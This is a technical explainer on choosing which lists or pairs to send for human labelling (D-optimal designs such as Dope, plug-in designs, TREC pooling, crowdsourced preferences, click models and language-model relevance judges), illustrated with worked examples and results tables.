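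In practice, the theorem first gives the learner a way to check its design, a use that *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) also emphasises. If the largest variance is $1.05d$, it is within 5% of the smallest achievable, and the learner can stop computing.

It also suggests using the Frank-Wolfe method, which repeatedly finds the list with the largest variance and moves some probability to it. Thekumparampil and colleagues point out that each step adds at most one list to the design, so the design stays small. Mukherjee and colleagues computed their designs with CVXPY, a general-purpose optimisation package, which took about 5 seconds for 100 lists and 50 seconds for 800.

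Finally, the number of lists that need labels depends on the number of features, not on the size of the collection. With 36 features, 666 lists are always enough, even if the developer has a million. This limit is less helpful when there are many features, since it rises to 5,050 lists with 100 features and to over eight million with 4,096, more than most developers have.

The guarantees also assume that every list's share of the budget is a whole number of queries. With a budget of 100, a list with probability 0.003 should get 0.3 queries. Rounding every share up fixes this but can add up to $d(d+1)/2$ queries, which may be several times the original budget. Mukherjee and colleagues leave the rounding error out of their bounds for simplicity. A developer with a small budget can accept a less precise design that uses fewer queries. For single differences, *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for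 Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* cites a method that needs only $d$ distinct queries and comes within a factor of order $\sqrt d$ of the optimum.

### A list that uniform sampling neglects

The simplest alternative is to choose lists uniformly at random. Mukherjee and colleagues construct a case in which this works badly. Each list has two responses, each described by three features, and labellers score the responses. In all lists but one, the responses are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). In the last list they are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so only that list provides information about the second feature.

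Suppose 99 of 100 lists are identical, and a share $p$ of the queries goes to the remaining, rare list. The design matrix is diagonal with entries $1-p$, $p$ and 1, so its determinant is $p(1-p)$, which is largest at $p=\tfrac12$. The D-optimal design therefore gives the rare list half of the queries, compared with 1% under uniform sampling. The other half can all go to any one of the identical lists.

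| Share of queries on the rare list | Squared error, common list | Squared error, rare list | Average over all 100 lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (uniform) | $2.01/n$ | $101/n$ | $3/n$ |
| 9% | $2.10/n$ | $12.1/n$ | $2.2/n$ |
| 50% (D-optimal) | $3/n$ | $3/n$ | $3/n$ |

On the rare list, uniform sampling needs about 34 times as many queries to match the accuracy of the D-optimal design. This ratio grows with the number of lists, $L$, because the error under uniform sampling increases with $L$ and the error under the optimal design does not.

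In the last column, uniform sampling and the D-optimal design have exactly the same expected error averaged over all lists. Sending about 9% of the queries to the rare list gives a lower average error than either. By the identity above, the average variance over lists is always exactly $d$ under uniform sampling, while under a D-optimal design every list has a variance of at most $d$. So the D-optimal design can't be worse than uniform sampling for average error in the scores, but it may be no better.

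Spending half the budget on the rare list makes sense if the list represents a type of medical question that the system must get right, but is wasteful if few users will ask about it. Mukherjee and colleagues mention an average over lists as a possible objective but leave it for future work.

### Error bounds for scores and rankings

For scores, the proof multiplies a design term, which is $d/n$ by the theorem, by an estimation term, which is at most $16d+8\log(1/\delta)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. For rankings, the design term is the same, but the estimation term comes from Zhu and colleagues' bound for the full likelihood. In the table below, $\Delta$ is the true difference in reward between two responses in a list, the sums run over all pairs in all lists, and $C$ is an unspecified constant.

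| Labels | Largest squared error on any list, up to a constant | Expected number of wrongly ordered pairs, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | $\dfrac{d^2+d\log(1/\delta)}{n}$ | $2\sum \exp\left(-\dfrac{\Delta^2 n}{8d}\right)$ |
| Rankings | $\dfrac{K^6\,(d^2+d\log(1/\delta))}{n}$ | $\sum \exp\left(-\dfrac{\Delta^2 n}{CK^4d}+d\right)$ |

Neither squared-error bound depends on the number of lists. One of the two factors of $d$ comes from requiring the bound to hold for every possible feature vector at once. Mukherjee and colleagues note that, for scores and a finite number of feature vectors, a logarithm can replace this factor.

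Taken literally, the factor $K^6$ means that moving from pairs to lists of five would multiply the bound by 244, even though a ranking of five responses contains more information than a comparison of two. Four of the six powers come from the bound of Zhu and colleagues, and the other two from the number of pairs in a list. Mukherjee and colleagues warn that the $K^4$ part may not be tight, and they add in their poster that a more careful analysis could reduce the dependence on $K$. Researchers studying adaptive selection disagree about whether longer lists must worsen a guarantee at all. The bound for scores has no such factor.

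Once there are enough labels, the bounds on wrongly ordered pairs shrink exponentially as more are added. With scores, 36 features and a reward difference of 0.5, the bound on the chance of a wrong order falls below 5% after about 4,250 queries. For a difference of 0.1, it takes about 106,000. For rankings, the extra $d$ in the exponent makes the bound useless until $n$ exceeds $CK^4d^2/\Delta^2$. These formulas show how the error scales, but they are far too conservative for setting a budget.

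Mukherjee and colleagues also acknowledge that a design optimal for prediction may not be optimal for ranking. They believe Dope is nearly optimal but have no matching lower bound.

### Experiments with simulated labellers

The 2024 experiments compare Dope with four alternatives. One samples lists uniformly. Another computes an optimal design after replacing each list with its average feature vector. A third clusters these averages and samples from the cluster centres. The fourth is APO, the adaptive method of Das and colleagues. Mukherjee and colleagues extended it to longer lists by splitting them into pairs. All results are averages over 100 runs.

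| Data | Lists and responses | Features | Labels | Queries for the same ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 400 lists of 4 | 36 | Scores | Dope improves fastest; no ratio given |
| Synthetic | 400 lists of 4 | 36 | Rankings | Dope 60, closest baselines 100 |
| Nectar | 2,000 lists of 5 | 100 | Rankings | Dope 150, APO 500 |
| Anthropic | 2,000 lists of 2 | 36 | Rankings | Dope 300, closest baselines 1,000 |

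Nectar contains 183,000 questions with seven answers each, and the Anthropic dataset has 161,000 questions with two answers each. Mukherjee and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each dataset. They used a language model to turn each question and each answer into 768 numbers, then used a random projection to reduce these to ten numbers for Nectar and six for the Anthropic dataset. They multiplied each of the question's numbers by each of the answer's numbers, which gave 100 features for Nectar and 36 for the Anthropic dataset.

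A saving of more than two thirds on both datasets is large, but the labels were simulated. Mukherjee and colleagues fitted a Plackett-Luce model to the preferences in each dataset, treated the fitted weights as the truth, and drew artificial rankings from them. The simulated labellers therefore follow the model exactly, with a reward that is linear in the same features the learner uses. Real labellers may care about things that six or ten compressed features leave out, and a design can't direct queries towards a feature it doesn't contain. The experiments are good evidence about selection when the model is right, but they don't test whether real labellers follow it. Mukherjee and colleagues leave the training of reward models for language models to future work.

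How well uniform sampling compares also depends on the data. On the Anthropic questions, it was among the closest competitors, level with APO and the design based on averages. Mukherjee and colleagues note that it is often competitive in real problems, where feature vectors may already cover the space fairly evenly.

In a further test on the synthetic ranking problem, they varied the number and length of the lists. Mukherjee and colleagues report these ranking losses for Dope:

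| Responses per list | 50 lists | 100 lists | 200 lists | 500 lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

They conclude that more lists make the problem harder and longer lists make it easier. The second conclusion conflicts with the $K^6$ in their bound, which supports their suspicion that the factor comes from the proof. But the evidence is weak, because the reported ranges overlap (0.57 ± 0.21 against 0.45 ± 0.15 for 500 lists) and there is no trend with 50 lists. It is also unclear what scale these figures use. The main experiments count wrongly ordered pairs per list, and on that scale 0.57 for lists of two would be worse than guessing. Longer lists also take more work to label, because ranking five responses involves ten pairwise judgments instead of one.

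### Worst-case designs and plug-in designs

A design for comparisons needs a substitute for the unknown factor $p(1-p)$, and there are two common ones.

A worst-case design uses the smallest value that the factor could take, as Dope does for rankings. The same constant then multiplies the whole matrix, and as *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* notes, multiplying the matrix by a constant never changes which design is optimal. The learner can therefore compute the design without knowing the constant. However, if two comparisons have the same feature differences, the design treats them as equally informative, even when one could go either way and the other has a nearly certain outcome.

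In a plug-in design, the learner estimates the weights from a first batch of labels, uses them to compute $p(1-p)$ for every pair, and solves the design problem again. Mukherjee and colleagues compared the two approaches on the synthetic ranking problem with lists of two and 500 queries. Each plug-in version used Dope's design for the first batch and the new design for the remaining queries. The last row uses the true weights, which no real learner has.

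| Method | Largest squared prediction error | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dope | 15.79 ± 1.08 | 0.107 ± 0.002 |
| Plug-in after 400 queries | 19.75 ± 1.48 | 0.104 ± 0.003 |
| Plug-in after 300 queries | 30.52 ± 3.00 | 0.103 ± 0.002 |
| Plug-in after 200 queries | 65.75 ± 13.71 | 0.114 ± 0.003 |
| Plug-in after 100 queries | 100.39 ± 10.72 | 0.142 ± 0.003 |
| D-optimal with the true weights | 9.22 ± 0.82 | 0.092 ± 0.002 |

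An early switch is harmful. One hundred comparisons are few for estimating 36 weights, and a design based on a bad estimate probably includes too few of the pairs that wrongly appear one-sided. For later switches, the two measures favor different designs. After 300 queries, the plug-in design has almost twice Dope's prediction error but a slightly lower ranking loss. Prediction error is measured on the single worst pair, where even Dope is off by about 4 points of reward, while ranking loss counts mistakes over all pairs. A developer who needs only the right order has no strong reason to prefer either design.

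The last row shows that using the true weights in the design cuts the prediction error by about 40% and the ranking loss by 14%. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that plug-in designs are not worth the added complexity. This is fair for the versions they tested, which updated the design only once, but a learner that updates it continually might get closer to the results in the last row.

Even the last row may not show the lowest possible prediction error, because the equivalence between D-optimal and G-optimal designs changes when pairs differ in $p(1-p)$. For example, suppose one pair isolates the name, with a factor of 0.105, and another isolates the caveat, with a factor of 0.197. The D-optimal design splits the queries evenly whatever the factors are, but to estimate both weights equally well, the learner would have to use about 65% of its queries on the name. *An Experimental Design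 Approach for Regret Minimization in Logistic Bandits* (Mason, Jun and Jain, 2022) makes the general point that the best worst-case variance is always $d$ in a linear model but can be much larger in a logistic model.

Mason and colleagues also study how good the first estimate must be for a plug-in design to come close to the true optimum, a question they say earlier work had mostly ignored. Their guarantee requires many queries. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, the smallest exploration budget that Mason and colleagues report is 6,536 queries, for a problem with only three features.

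Later work has continued to use plug-in designs. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies one to reward models for language models, using preference probabilities from the current best model. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) bounds the error from estimating the information separately from the error due to the numerical solver and rounding. This separation is useful because the solver can be nearly exact even when the first batch of labels was too small to estimate the information well.

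### When a pair's order is already clear

D-optimal and G-optimal designs are based only on how uncertain each prediction is. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that this wastes labels if the aim is to order given pairs correctly. For example, if the confidence interval for the difference in reward runs from 1 to 5 for one pair and from −0.2 to 0.4 for another, a rule based on width would query the first pair because its interval is wider. But the order of that pair is already clear, since its whole interval is above zero. Only the second pair's order is still uncertain, because its interval includes zero.

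For each pair, their adaptive greedy rule subtracts the size of the estimated difference from half the width of the interval, then queries the pair with the highest result. Here the first pair gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the second gets 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the learner queries the second.

The greedy rule can take far fewer labels than a rule based on width. In an example from Zhao and Jun, each of $d$ pairs isolates a different feature, and the difference in reward is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number $\varepsilon$. A rule based on width keeps refining its estimates for all the pairs until the hardest one is settled, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The greedy rule takes on the order of $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, leaving out constants and logarithms. Zhao and Jun also report better sample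 efficiency than existing methods on real preference datasets and synthetic data.

The confidence intervals are valid only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels, but an adaptive algorithm uses earlier labels to choose later pairs. A second algorithm, which has a general guarantee, therefore gets new labels for every pair it selected and computes the final weights from those labels alone. The greedy rule avoids this relabelling, but its advantage is proven only for the special case above.

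The argument also depends on what the developer will do with the weights. A reward model that only chooses between the two responses in each pair will make the same choice whether the difference is 1 or 5. But if the developer trains a language model to maximise the reward, the size of the difference affects how strongly training favours one response, so the wide interval still matters. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) observes that earlier optimal designs mainly target the learned preferences or reward model. A developer who uses these designs to get a better language model has to assume that improving the learned preferences or reward model also improves the language model trained on them, which Zhao and Jun describe as an open question.

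## Collecting judgments from people who label search results

Mukherjee and colleagues based Dope's version for scores on web search, where a labeller reads a query and a page that a search engine returned for it, then grades how well the page serves the query. Researchers call this grade a relevance judgment. Engineers use relevance judgments to train ranking systems and to decide which of several systems is best. In these comparisons, an ungraded page can cause a good system to rank lower than it should.

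### The labeller's task

Many public relevance judgments come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organises. Research teams submit their search systems' results for a set of queries, and NIST's assessors grade them. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) reports that historically most of these assessors were retired intelligence analysts, and stresses that each judgment is one person's opinion.

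Assessors use different scales for short passages and for whole documents. *Overview of the TREC 2022 deep learning track* (2025) describes the passage scale, and *Overview of the TREC 2021 deep learning track* (2025) describes the document scale.

| Grade | Passages | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Is dedicated to the query and has the exact answer | Deserves to be a top result |
| 2 | Has some answer, but an unclear or buried one | Gives substantial information |
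| 1 | Seems related but does not answer | Gives some information, perhaps very little |
| 0 | Has nothing to do with the query | Gives no useful information |

Merging passage and document judgments can cause errors because measures that require yes-or-no labels count a grade of 1 as irrelevant for passages but relevant for documents. For example, a text on the history of South Africa's presidency that never names the current president could get a 1 on either scale, so the same text could be counted both ways.

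Mukherjee and colleagues also cite MS MARCO, a large dataset of Bing queries, as an example of how people judge relevance, but its labels come from a different task. *MS MARCO* (2016) explains that a human editor sees Bing's ten highest-ranked passages, in order, and writes an answer to the query. The label records which passage the editor used. An editor who finds the answer in the second passage has little reason to mark an equally good eighth one. Labelling this way is closer to picking a favourite from a set, the first step of the Plackett-Luce model, than to scoring ten passages separately. *Investigating the Successes and Failures of BERT for Passage Re-Ranking* (2019) warns that an unmarked passage may still be relevant. The 6,980 development queries it examines have about one marked passage each on average, and some 1,242 of them have none.

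### Pooling, and the pages outside the pool

TREC merges results from many search systems, whereas MS MARCO takes all its candidates from one engine. TREC's organisers take the top pages from each system, down to a fixed depth, and remove duplicates. Assessors grade every page in the resulting pool. A page outside the pool gets no grade, and the usual scoring rule counts it as irrelevant. The reasoning, which Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022) describe in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, is that a pool with enough top results from varied and effective systems will include most of the relevant pages.

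For example, search engines A and B look for pages that contain the words in the query "South African president", and each returns four pages. Two pages appear on both lists, so the pool has six pages. A labeller marks pages 1, 3 and 5 as relevant.

Later a developer builds engine C, which matches meaning instead of words. It finds pages 7 and 8, two news reports that Cyril Ramaphosa has taken the oath of office. Both are relevant, but neither contains the query's words, so A and B missed them and nobody has graded them.

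The standard measure for such lists is normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It gives more credit to relevant pages near the top:

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\frac{g_r}{\log_2(r+1)},$$

where $g_r$ is the gain of the page at rank $r$, here 1 if relevant and 0 if not. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ordering gives nDCG, which is at most 1. With $k=10$, researchers write nDCG@10. Here $k$ is 4.

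| Engine | Pages returned, in order | nDCG with the original pool | nDCG after a labeller grades pages 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| B | 1, 3, 5, 6 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| C | 7, 1, 8, 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All four of C's results are relevant, but C ranks last until someone grades two more pages. Grading them raises the score of the best possible ordering, so the scores of A and B fall by the same factor and their relative order stays the same. With many queries, this factor varies by query, so the average scores of A and B could in principle switch order.

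*On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) distinguishes a pool's fairness to the systems that supplied it from its reusability, which is fairness to later systems. The pool above is fair to A and B but not reusable. The same paper cites an earlier finding that pools too small for their collection favour systems that retrieve documents containing the words in the topic's title, much as in the example.

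Organisers can guarantee that every document counted in a participating system's score has been graded. In *NeuCLIRBench* (2025), a benchmark for search across languages, every participating system contributed at least its top 20 documents for grading, and the main measure uses only the top 20. A system that arrives later may have documents in its top 20 that nobody graded.

### How much the missing grades matter

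In a 2022 paper, Voorhees and colleagues tested whether a well-made pool had missed relevant documents. They used the TREC-8 collection of 1999, which has about 525,000 documents and 50 queries. Its pools combined the top 100 documents from each of 71 systems and required 86,830 judgments, or about 1,700 per query. The researchers ran two keyword systems and three neural ones on the same queries, then pooled their top 50 results with those of older systems that had not contributed to the original pools. Assessors graded 3,842 documents that nobody had judged before, and only 158, about 4%, were relevant.

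The researchers then ranked 134 sets of results twice, once with the old judgments and once with the enlarged set. The two rankings were almost identical. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.993 for average precision and 0.999 for precision in the first ten results.

This is reassuring about TREC-8, but few collections have pools like it. Thirteen of its submissions came from people who had worked on the searches by hand, and such submissions contributed most of the relevant documents that only one team found. Voorhees and colleagues also say that as collections grow, pooling cannot keep producing reliable judgments unless budgets grow too. The neural systems they tested were competitive but not the best of their time.

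Smaller pools can do more harm. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, pooled the top 100 results of 11 systems on four benchmarks, which gave fewer than 400 documents per query. For each of six families of systems, they then removed the documents that only that family had found and counted them as irrelevant. On TREC-COVID, a benchmark of questions about the pandemic, the removals reversed the order of two systems ten times, and one system lost 0.055 of nDCG@10. There were eight reversals on FiQA, a set of financial questions, one on a second financial benchmark, and none on Natural Questions, where the families found more of the same documents. The harm therefore depends on how much a new system's results overlap with those of the old systems, which the developer can measure before paying for any labels.

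The pooling rule counts every ungraded page as irrelevant and gives it a zero, whatever its features, so it only loosely resembles the pessimism of offline learning. If an engineer trains the next engine on those zeros, the engine learns to treat pages like 7 and 8 as irrelevant.

### Why the theory puts the same labellers in two settings

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that a search labeller scores every page in a given list, while Thekumparampil and colleagues start with a large number of pages, of which "annotators can only label a top few", so someone must choose which ones to label. Both arrangements occur in practice, and they differ in how much the learner controls.

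In the TREC 2021 reranking task, the organisers gave each team the same 100 candidate documents per query, all from one retrieval toolkit. If a developer must send each query's whole list to a labeller, the lists are fixed and the developer can choose only which queries to have labelled. NIST has made this kind of choice because its budget did not cover all 200 test queries. *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020) reports that NIST selected 43 queries for each task in 2019, and *Overview of the TREC 2020 deep learning track* (2021) reports that it selected 45 for documents and 54 for passages the next year. Dope automates this kind of choice to get the best estimate of a weight vector, whereas NIST wanted a reusable collection.

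The developer could instead choose which five of the same 100 documents a labeller grades. Thekumparampil and colleagues assume this setup in a method that they also test on TREC data.

In TREC 2022, earlier labels determined which passages assessors saw next. For each query, a procedure called continuous active learning ranked the passages using the judgments so far, and assessors graded the next 25. This is adaptive selection, but its purpose was to build a test collection. The procedure looks for passages that are probably relevant, so that later systems aren't penalized for retrieving them. An optimal design instead aims to estimate the learner's weights precisely, and a passage whose grade the learner can already predict may add little to that precision.

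In all these arrangements, people can grade only pages that someone has already found. Suppose a feature is 1 when a page contains the query's words and 0 otherwise. Every page in the pool from engines A and B contains those words, so the developer cannot learn the feature's weight from comparisons, or use scores to separate it from the general level of the grades. To learn the weight, the developer needs engine C, or at least a few pages from outside the pool.

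A developer who can add pages and choose which ones to grade should therefore use theory for chosen sets. A developer who buys a fixed collection should use theory for given sets, even if the seller chose the pages carefully.

### Grades or side-by-side choices

A labeller can also look at two documents and say which is more relevant. In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) compare this with grading on the same material, in an experiment first presented in 2017. They took 12 queries from TREC and 12 documents for each query, four from each of three relevance levels. Paid workers on a crowdsourcing site graded the documents on a three-point scale. In other tasks, workers compared all 66 pairs of documents for each query, with or without the option of a tie. At least three workers judged each item.

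| | Grades | Pairs, no ties | Pairs, ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between workers (Fleiss' $\kappa$) | 0.170 | 0.498 | 0.253 |
| Total cost | $9.36 | $62.10 | $76.80 |
| Average seconds to decide | 2.60 | 1.79 | 2.07 |
| Average seconds including reading | 24.24 | 34.17 | 32.43 |

Fleiss' $\kappa$ is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Workers agreed far more on forced choices than on grades. When Hui and Berberich merge the two relevant grades, leaving two options instead of three, $\kappa$ for grades rises only to 0.269, so the number of options does not explain the difference. When workers could also declare a tie, their agreement was no longer statistically significantly higher than on grades.

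The agreement cost over six times as much. An earlier study by Carterette and colleagues, which Hui and Berberich cite, found that trained judges took 40% less time to state a preference than to assign a grade. The crowd workers also decided faster on preferences, but they had to read two documents for each one. At the average times in the table, one worker takes about 5 minutes to grade 12 documents and about 38 minutes to judge all 66 pairs.

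Most of those pairs may be unnecessary. If preferences are transitive, meaning that a labeller who prefers page A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, the labeller can sort the pages without comparing every pair. Merge sort needs at most 33 comparisons for 12 pages, and at most 573 for 100 pages, which have 4,950 possible pairs. For 12 pages, making 33 comparisons still takes almost four times as long as grading the pages.

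When Hui and Berberich combined the workers' votes, 96% of document triples were transitive without ties, compared with the 75% that coin flips would give. With ties allowed, 75% of triples were transitive, but only 32% of those with at least two ties were. A labeller may see no difference between pages 1 and 2, or between 2 and 3, and still prefer 1 to 3. So a developer who plans to save money by sorting should not offer a tie.

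These figures probably overstate how well side-by-side choices work. Because of the way Hui and Berberich sampled, 48 of the 66 pairs for each query had different TREC grades. Near the top of a good engine's results, most pages are similar, so more of the choices are close. Side-by-side choices also don't show how relevant each page is, which is information an engine needs if it must sometimes report that it has found nothing useful.

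### Clicks are not judgments

A search engine also collects huge numbers of clicks for free. But which pages a user notices and reads depends on where they appear in the results, whereas a paid labeller reads the page that the task presents.

Grant and Leslie (2020), in *Learning to Rank under Multinomial Logit Choice*, describe three models of this effect. In the cascade model, a user reads down the list and stops at the first click, so the pages below it get no verdict at all. In the position-based model, the user looks at each slot with its own probability and may click several pages. Grant and Leslie propose a third, in which the user considers the whole list and makes one choice or none. The probability of a click on slot $k$ is

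$$P(\text{click on }k)=\frac{\lambda_k\alpha_k}{1+\sum_{v}\lambda_v\alpha_v},$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the attractiveness of the page in slot $k$ and $\lambda_k$ the prominence of the slot.

Suppose the top slot has prominence 1 and holds a page with attractiveness 0.5, while the second slot has prominence 0.5 and holds a better page with attractiveness 0.8. Then 26% of users click the weaker page, 21% click the better one, and 53% click neither. If the engine swaps the pages, 39% click the better one and 12% click the weaker one.

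If the engine never swaps the two pages, we can't tell which is better, no matter how much traffic there is. The clicks determine only the products $\lambda_k\alpha_k$, here 0.5 and 0.4, and a product of 0.4 could come from a good page in a poor slot or a mediocre page in a good slot. The PRISM pair had the same problem, because the labels gave the sum of two weights but neither weight. Here too, the learner must vary what it shows, at the risk of showing users a worse order.

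An engineer also can't assume that slots lower on a page are less prominent. Grant and Leslie mention a partner company whose last homepage slot drew more clicks than the slots in the middle.

Position can affect paid labels too. MS MARCO's editors saw the passages in Bing's order, which may have led them to use earlier passages more often. Hui and Berberich avoided this by shuffling each pair. Shuffling has almost no downside in a paid labelling task, but it makes a live search engine worse.

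### Language models as relevance judges

If a language model could grade pages as people do, a developer could use it to grade every new page that a new system finds, which would mostly solve the pooling problem. Nelson and colleagues at the bank JPMorganChase propose this. They had GPT-4.1 grade each document in their pools from 0 to 2, one at a time. Because systems often retrieve the same documents, this took about 650,000 judgments instead of 1.9 million. The researchers then compared the ranking of the 11 systems based on these grades with the ranking based on human labels.

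| Benchmark | Rank correlation of systems, nDCG@10 | Pairs of systems in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.95 | 91% |
| FiQA | 0.91 | 89% |
| FinRAGBench-V (financial documents) | 0.91 | 89% |
| TREC-COVID | 0.69 | 78% |

Most of the disagreements involve nearly tied systems. For 20 of the 27 pairs in the wrong order, the order based on human labels is itself uncertain when the researchers resample the queries. Still, the weakest result comes from TREC-COVID, the benchmark with by far the most human labels per query. Nelson and colleagues attribute this weak result to the specialised subject and the expert assessors.

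Agreement on single documents is lower. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) reports agreement of 0.33 to 0.55 between prompted models and human assessors, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Changing only the prompt moved GPT-4o's agreement between 0.40 and 0.54, and larger models and reasoning models had no consistent advantage. The models differ mainly in how relevant a page must be before they label it relevant, which affects individual labels more than the order of systems. That may be acceptable for someone who only has to choose a search engine, but it is a more serious problem for a learner that fits a reward to the individual grades.

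*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) examines a common complaint, that LLM judges grade too generously. Nelson and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's grades raised average nDCG by 0.1% to 51%, depending on the benchmark. The standard deviation of this inflation between systems reached 12.8 percentage points, enough to change the order of systems with similar scores, although they regard the inflation as roughly uniform across systems.

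A second language model is a poor check on the first. On TREC-COVID, Nelson and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its ranking of the systems had a correlation of 0.89 with GPT-4.1's, compared with 0.69 between GPT-4.1's ranking and the one from human labels. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026) cites a similar finding by Fröbe and colleagues that language models agree with one another more than with human assessors. If models share a mistake, adding more of them makes the labels look more reliable without correcting it.

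Language models can also compare pages side by side, and they then face the same missing level as people do. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, combine the two kinds of judgment. A model first compares a query's pages in groups of ten, which gives each page $i$ a Bradley-Terry score $\theta_i$. It then answers five yes-or-no questions about every page, such as whether the page directly answers the query. The chance of a yes to question $c$ for query $j$ is

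$$P(\text{yes})=\sigma\big(\gamma_c(\tau_j\theta_i+\alpha_j-\beta_c)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta_c$ the difficulty of the question and $\gamma_c$ how sharply it separates good pages from bad. The numbers $\alpha_j$ and $\tau_j$ shift and stretch each query's scores onto a common scale.

For the question about a direct answer, the fitted difficulty is 0.71 and the sharpness is 1.16. Suppose two pages each score 1 in the comparisons for their own query, with $\tau_j=1$ for both queries but a shift of 1 for the first page's query and −2 for the second's. Although both pages beat their rivals by the same amount, the chance of a yes is 82% for the first page and 12% for the second, because the second had much worse rivals.

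Schmidt and colleagues checked the method against grades from 46 paid annotators who did not know which system had returned a page. The correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade rose from 0.54 before the calibration to 0.80 after it. Within a query, the model correctly ordered pairs of passages with different NIST grades 87% of the time on TREC's 2019 data and 83% on the 2020 data. These results are strong evidence that careful questions help, but the researchers work at Cohere, whose own rerankers (systems that reorder search results) are among the 14 they compare.

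Measuring how often models agree with people does not address every objection to model judgments. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) examines whether models that give the right grade do so for the right reason. If they don't, a page's author can exploit the wrong reason, and Alaofi and colleagues reported in 2024 that models can be fooled into labelling a document as relevant. Clarke and Dietz argued in a 2025 paper that model judgments still cannot replace human ones.

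Using a model as the judge can also make the evaluation circular. In the measure that Schmidt and colleagues propose, the best possible ranking is by definition the judge's own order. A reranker that copied the judge, including its mistakes, would therefore get a perfect score, and one that corrected those mistakes would lose points. Schmidt and colleagues can detect such a failure with their human grades, because people gave them without seeing the model's scores. A developer who replaces all the labellers with a model loses this check.

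## Choosing which responses to put side by side

Optimal design still applies when a developer can group a hundred retrieved pages, or a hundred answers to one prompt, in any way. The list of sets to choose from then includes every possible group. This longer list contains better comparisons, but it soon becomes too long for a computer to go through.

### Four responses, paired in two ways

Suppose that four answers to a question have two features. The first measures how fully the answer explains, and the second how friendly it sounds:

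$$a=(1,0),\quad b=(0,1),\quad c=(0.8,0),\quad d=(0,0.8).$$

The developer wants to know which of the two qualities people value more, so the comparison between $a$ and $b$ matters most.

In the first case, the developer has bought a collection with only two pairs, $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$. Their feature differences are (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). The best design splits the labels evenly, which gives

$$V=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0.04&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.04\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.02&0\\0&0.02\end{pmatrix},\qquad V^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}50&0\\0&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

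The variance $z^\top V^{-1}z$ is $0.2^2\times 50=2$ for both pairs. This equals the number of features, so by the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem the design is optimal.

In the second case, the developer may form any of the six possible pairs. The best design now splits the labels evenly between $\{a,d\}$ and $\{b,c\}$, whose differences are (1, −0.8) and (−0.8, 1):

$$V=\begin{pmatrix}0.82&-0.8\\-0.8&0.82\end{pmatrix},\qquad V^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.0324}\begin{pmatrix}0.82&0.8\\0.8&0.82\end{pmatrix}.$$

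| Pair | Feature difference | Variance, design for the two given pairs | Variance, design for all six pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a,b\}$ | (1, −1) | 100 | 1.23 |
| $\{a,c\}$ | (0.2, 0) | 2 | 1.01 |
| $\{a,d\}$ | (1, −0.8) | 82 | 2 |
| $\{b,c\}$ | (−0.8, 1) | 82 | 2 |
| $\{b,d\}$ | (0, 0.2) | 2 | 1.01 |
| $\{c,d\}$ | (0.8, −0.8) | 64 | 0.79 |

No value in the last column exceeds 2, so this design is also optimal, passing the same test as the first with the same value. But after $n$ labels, the variance for comparing $a$ with $b$ is $100/n$ under the first design and $1.23/n$ under the second, so the first needs 81 times as many labels for the same precision.

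These figures leave out the logistic factor $p(1-p)$, on the assumption that it is the same for every pair. If all the contests are nearly even, the factor is about 0.25, so the true variances are about four times as large. With 1,000 labels, the standard error of the difference between $a$ and $b$ is then 0.63 under the first design and 0.07 under the second.

The given pairs do badly because the two responses in each are so similar. Comparing $a$ with $c$ shows what a fifth of the first feature is worth, so the learner has to multiply that estimate, and its error, by five. The second design never compares $a$ with $b$ either, but it lets the learner estimate their difference almost as well as if every label had gone to that pair, which would give $1/n$.

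A design is optimal only relative to the sets the designer could choose from. In the first case, the theorem guarantees that no other way of dividing labels between $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$ has a smaller worst-case variance on those two pairs, but the guarantee doesn't cover comparing $a$ with $b$, which wasn't an available pair. So someone who reads that a dataset came from an optimal design should ask which sets were available and whether the trained system will have to make comparisons that were not among them.

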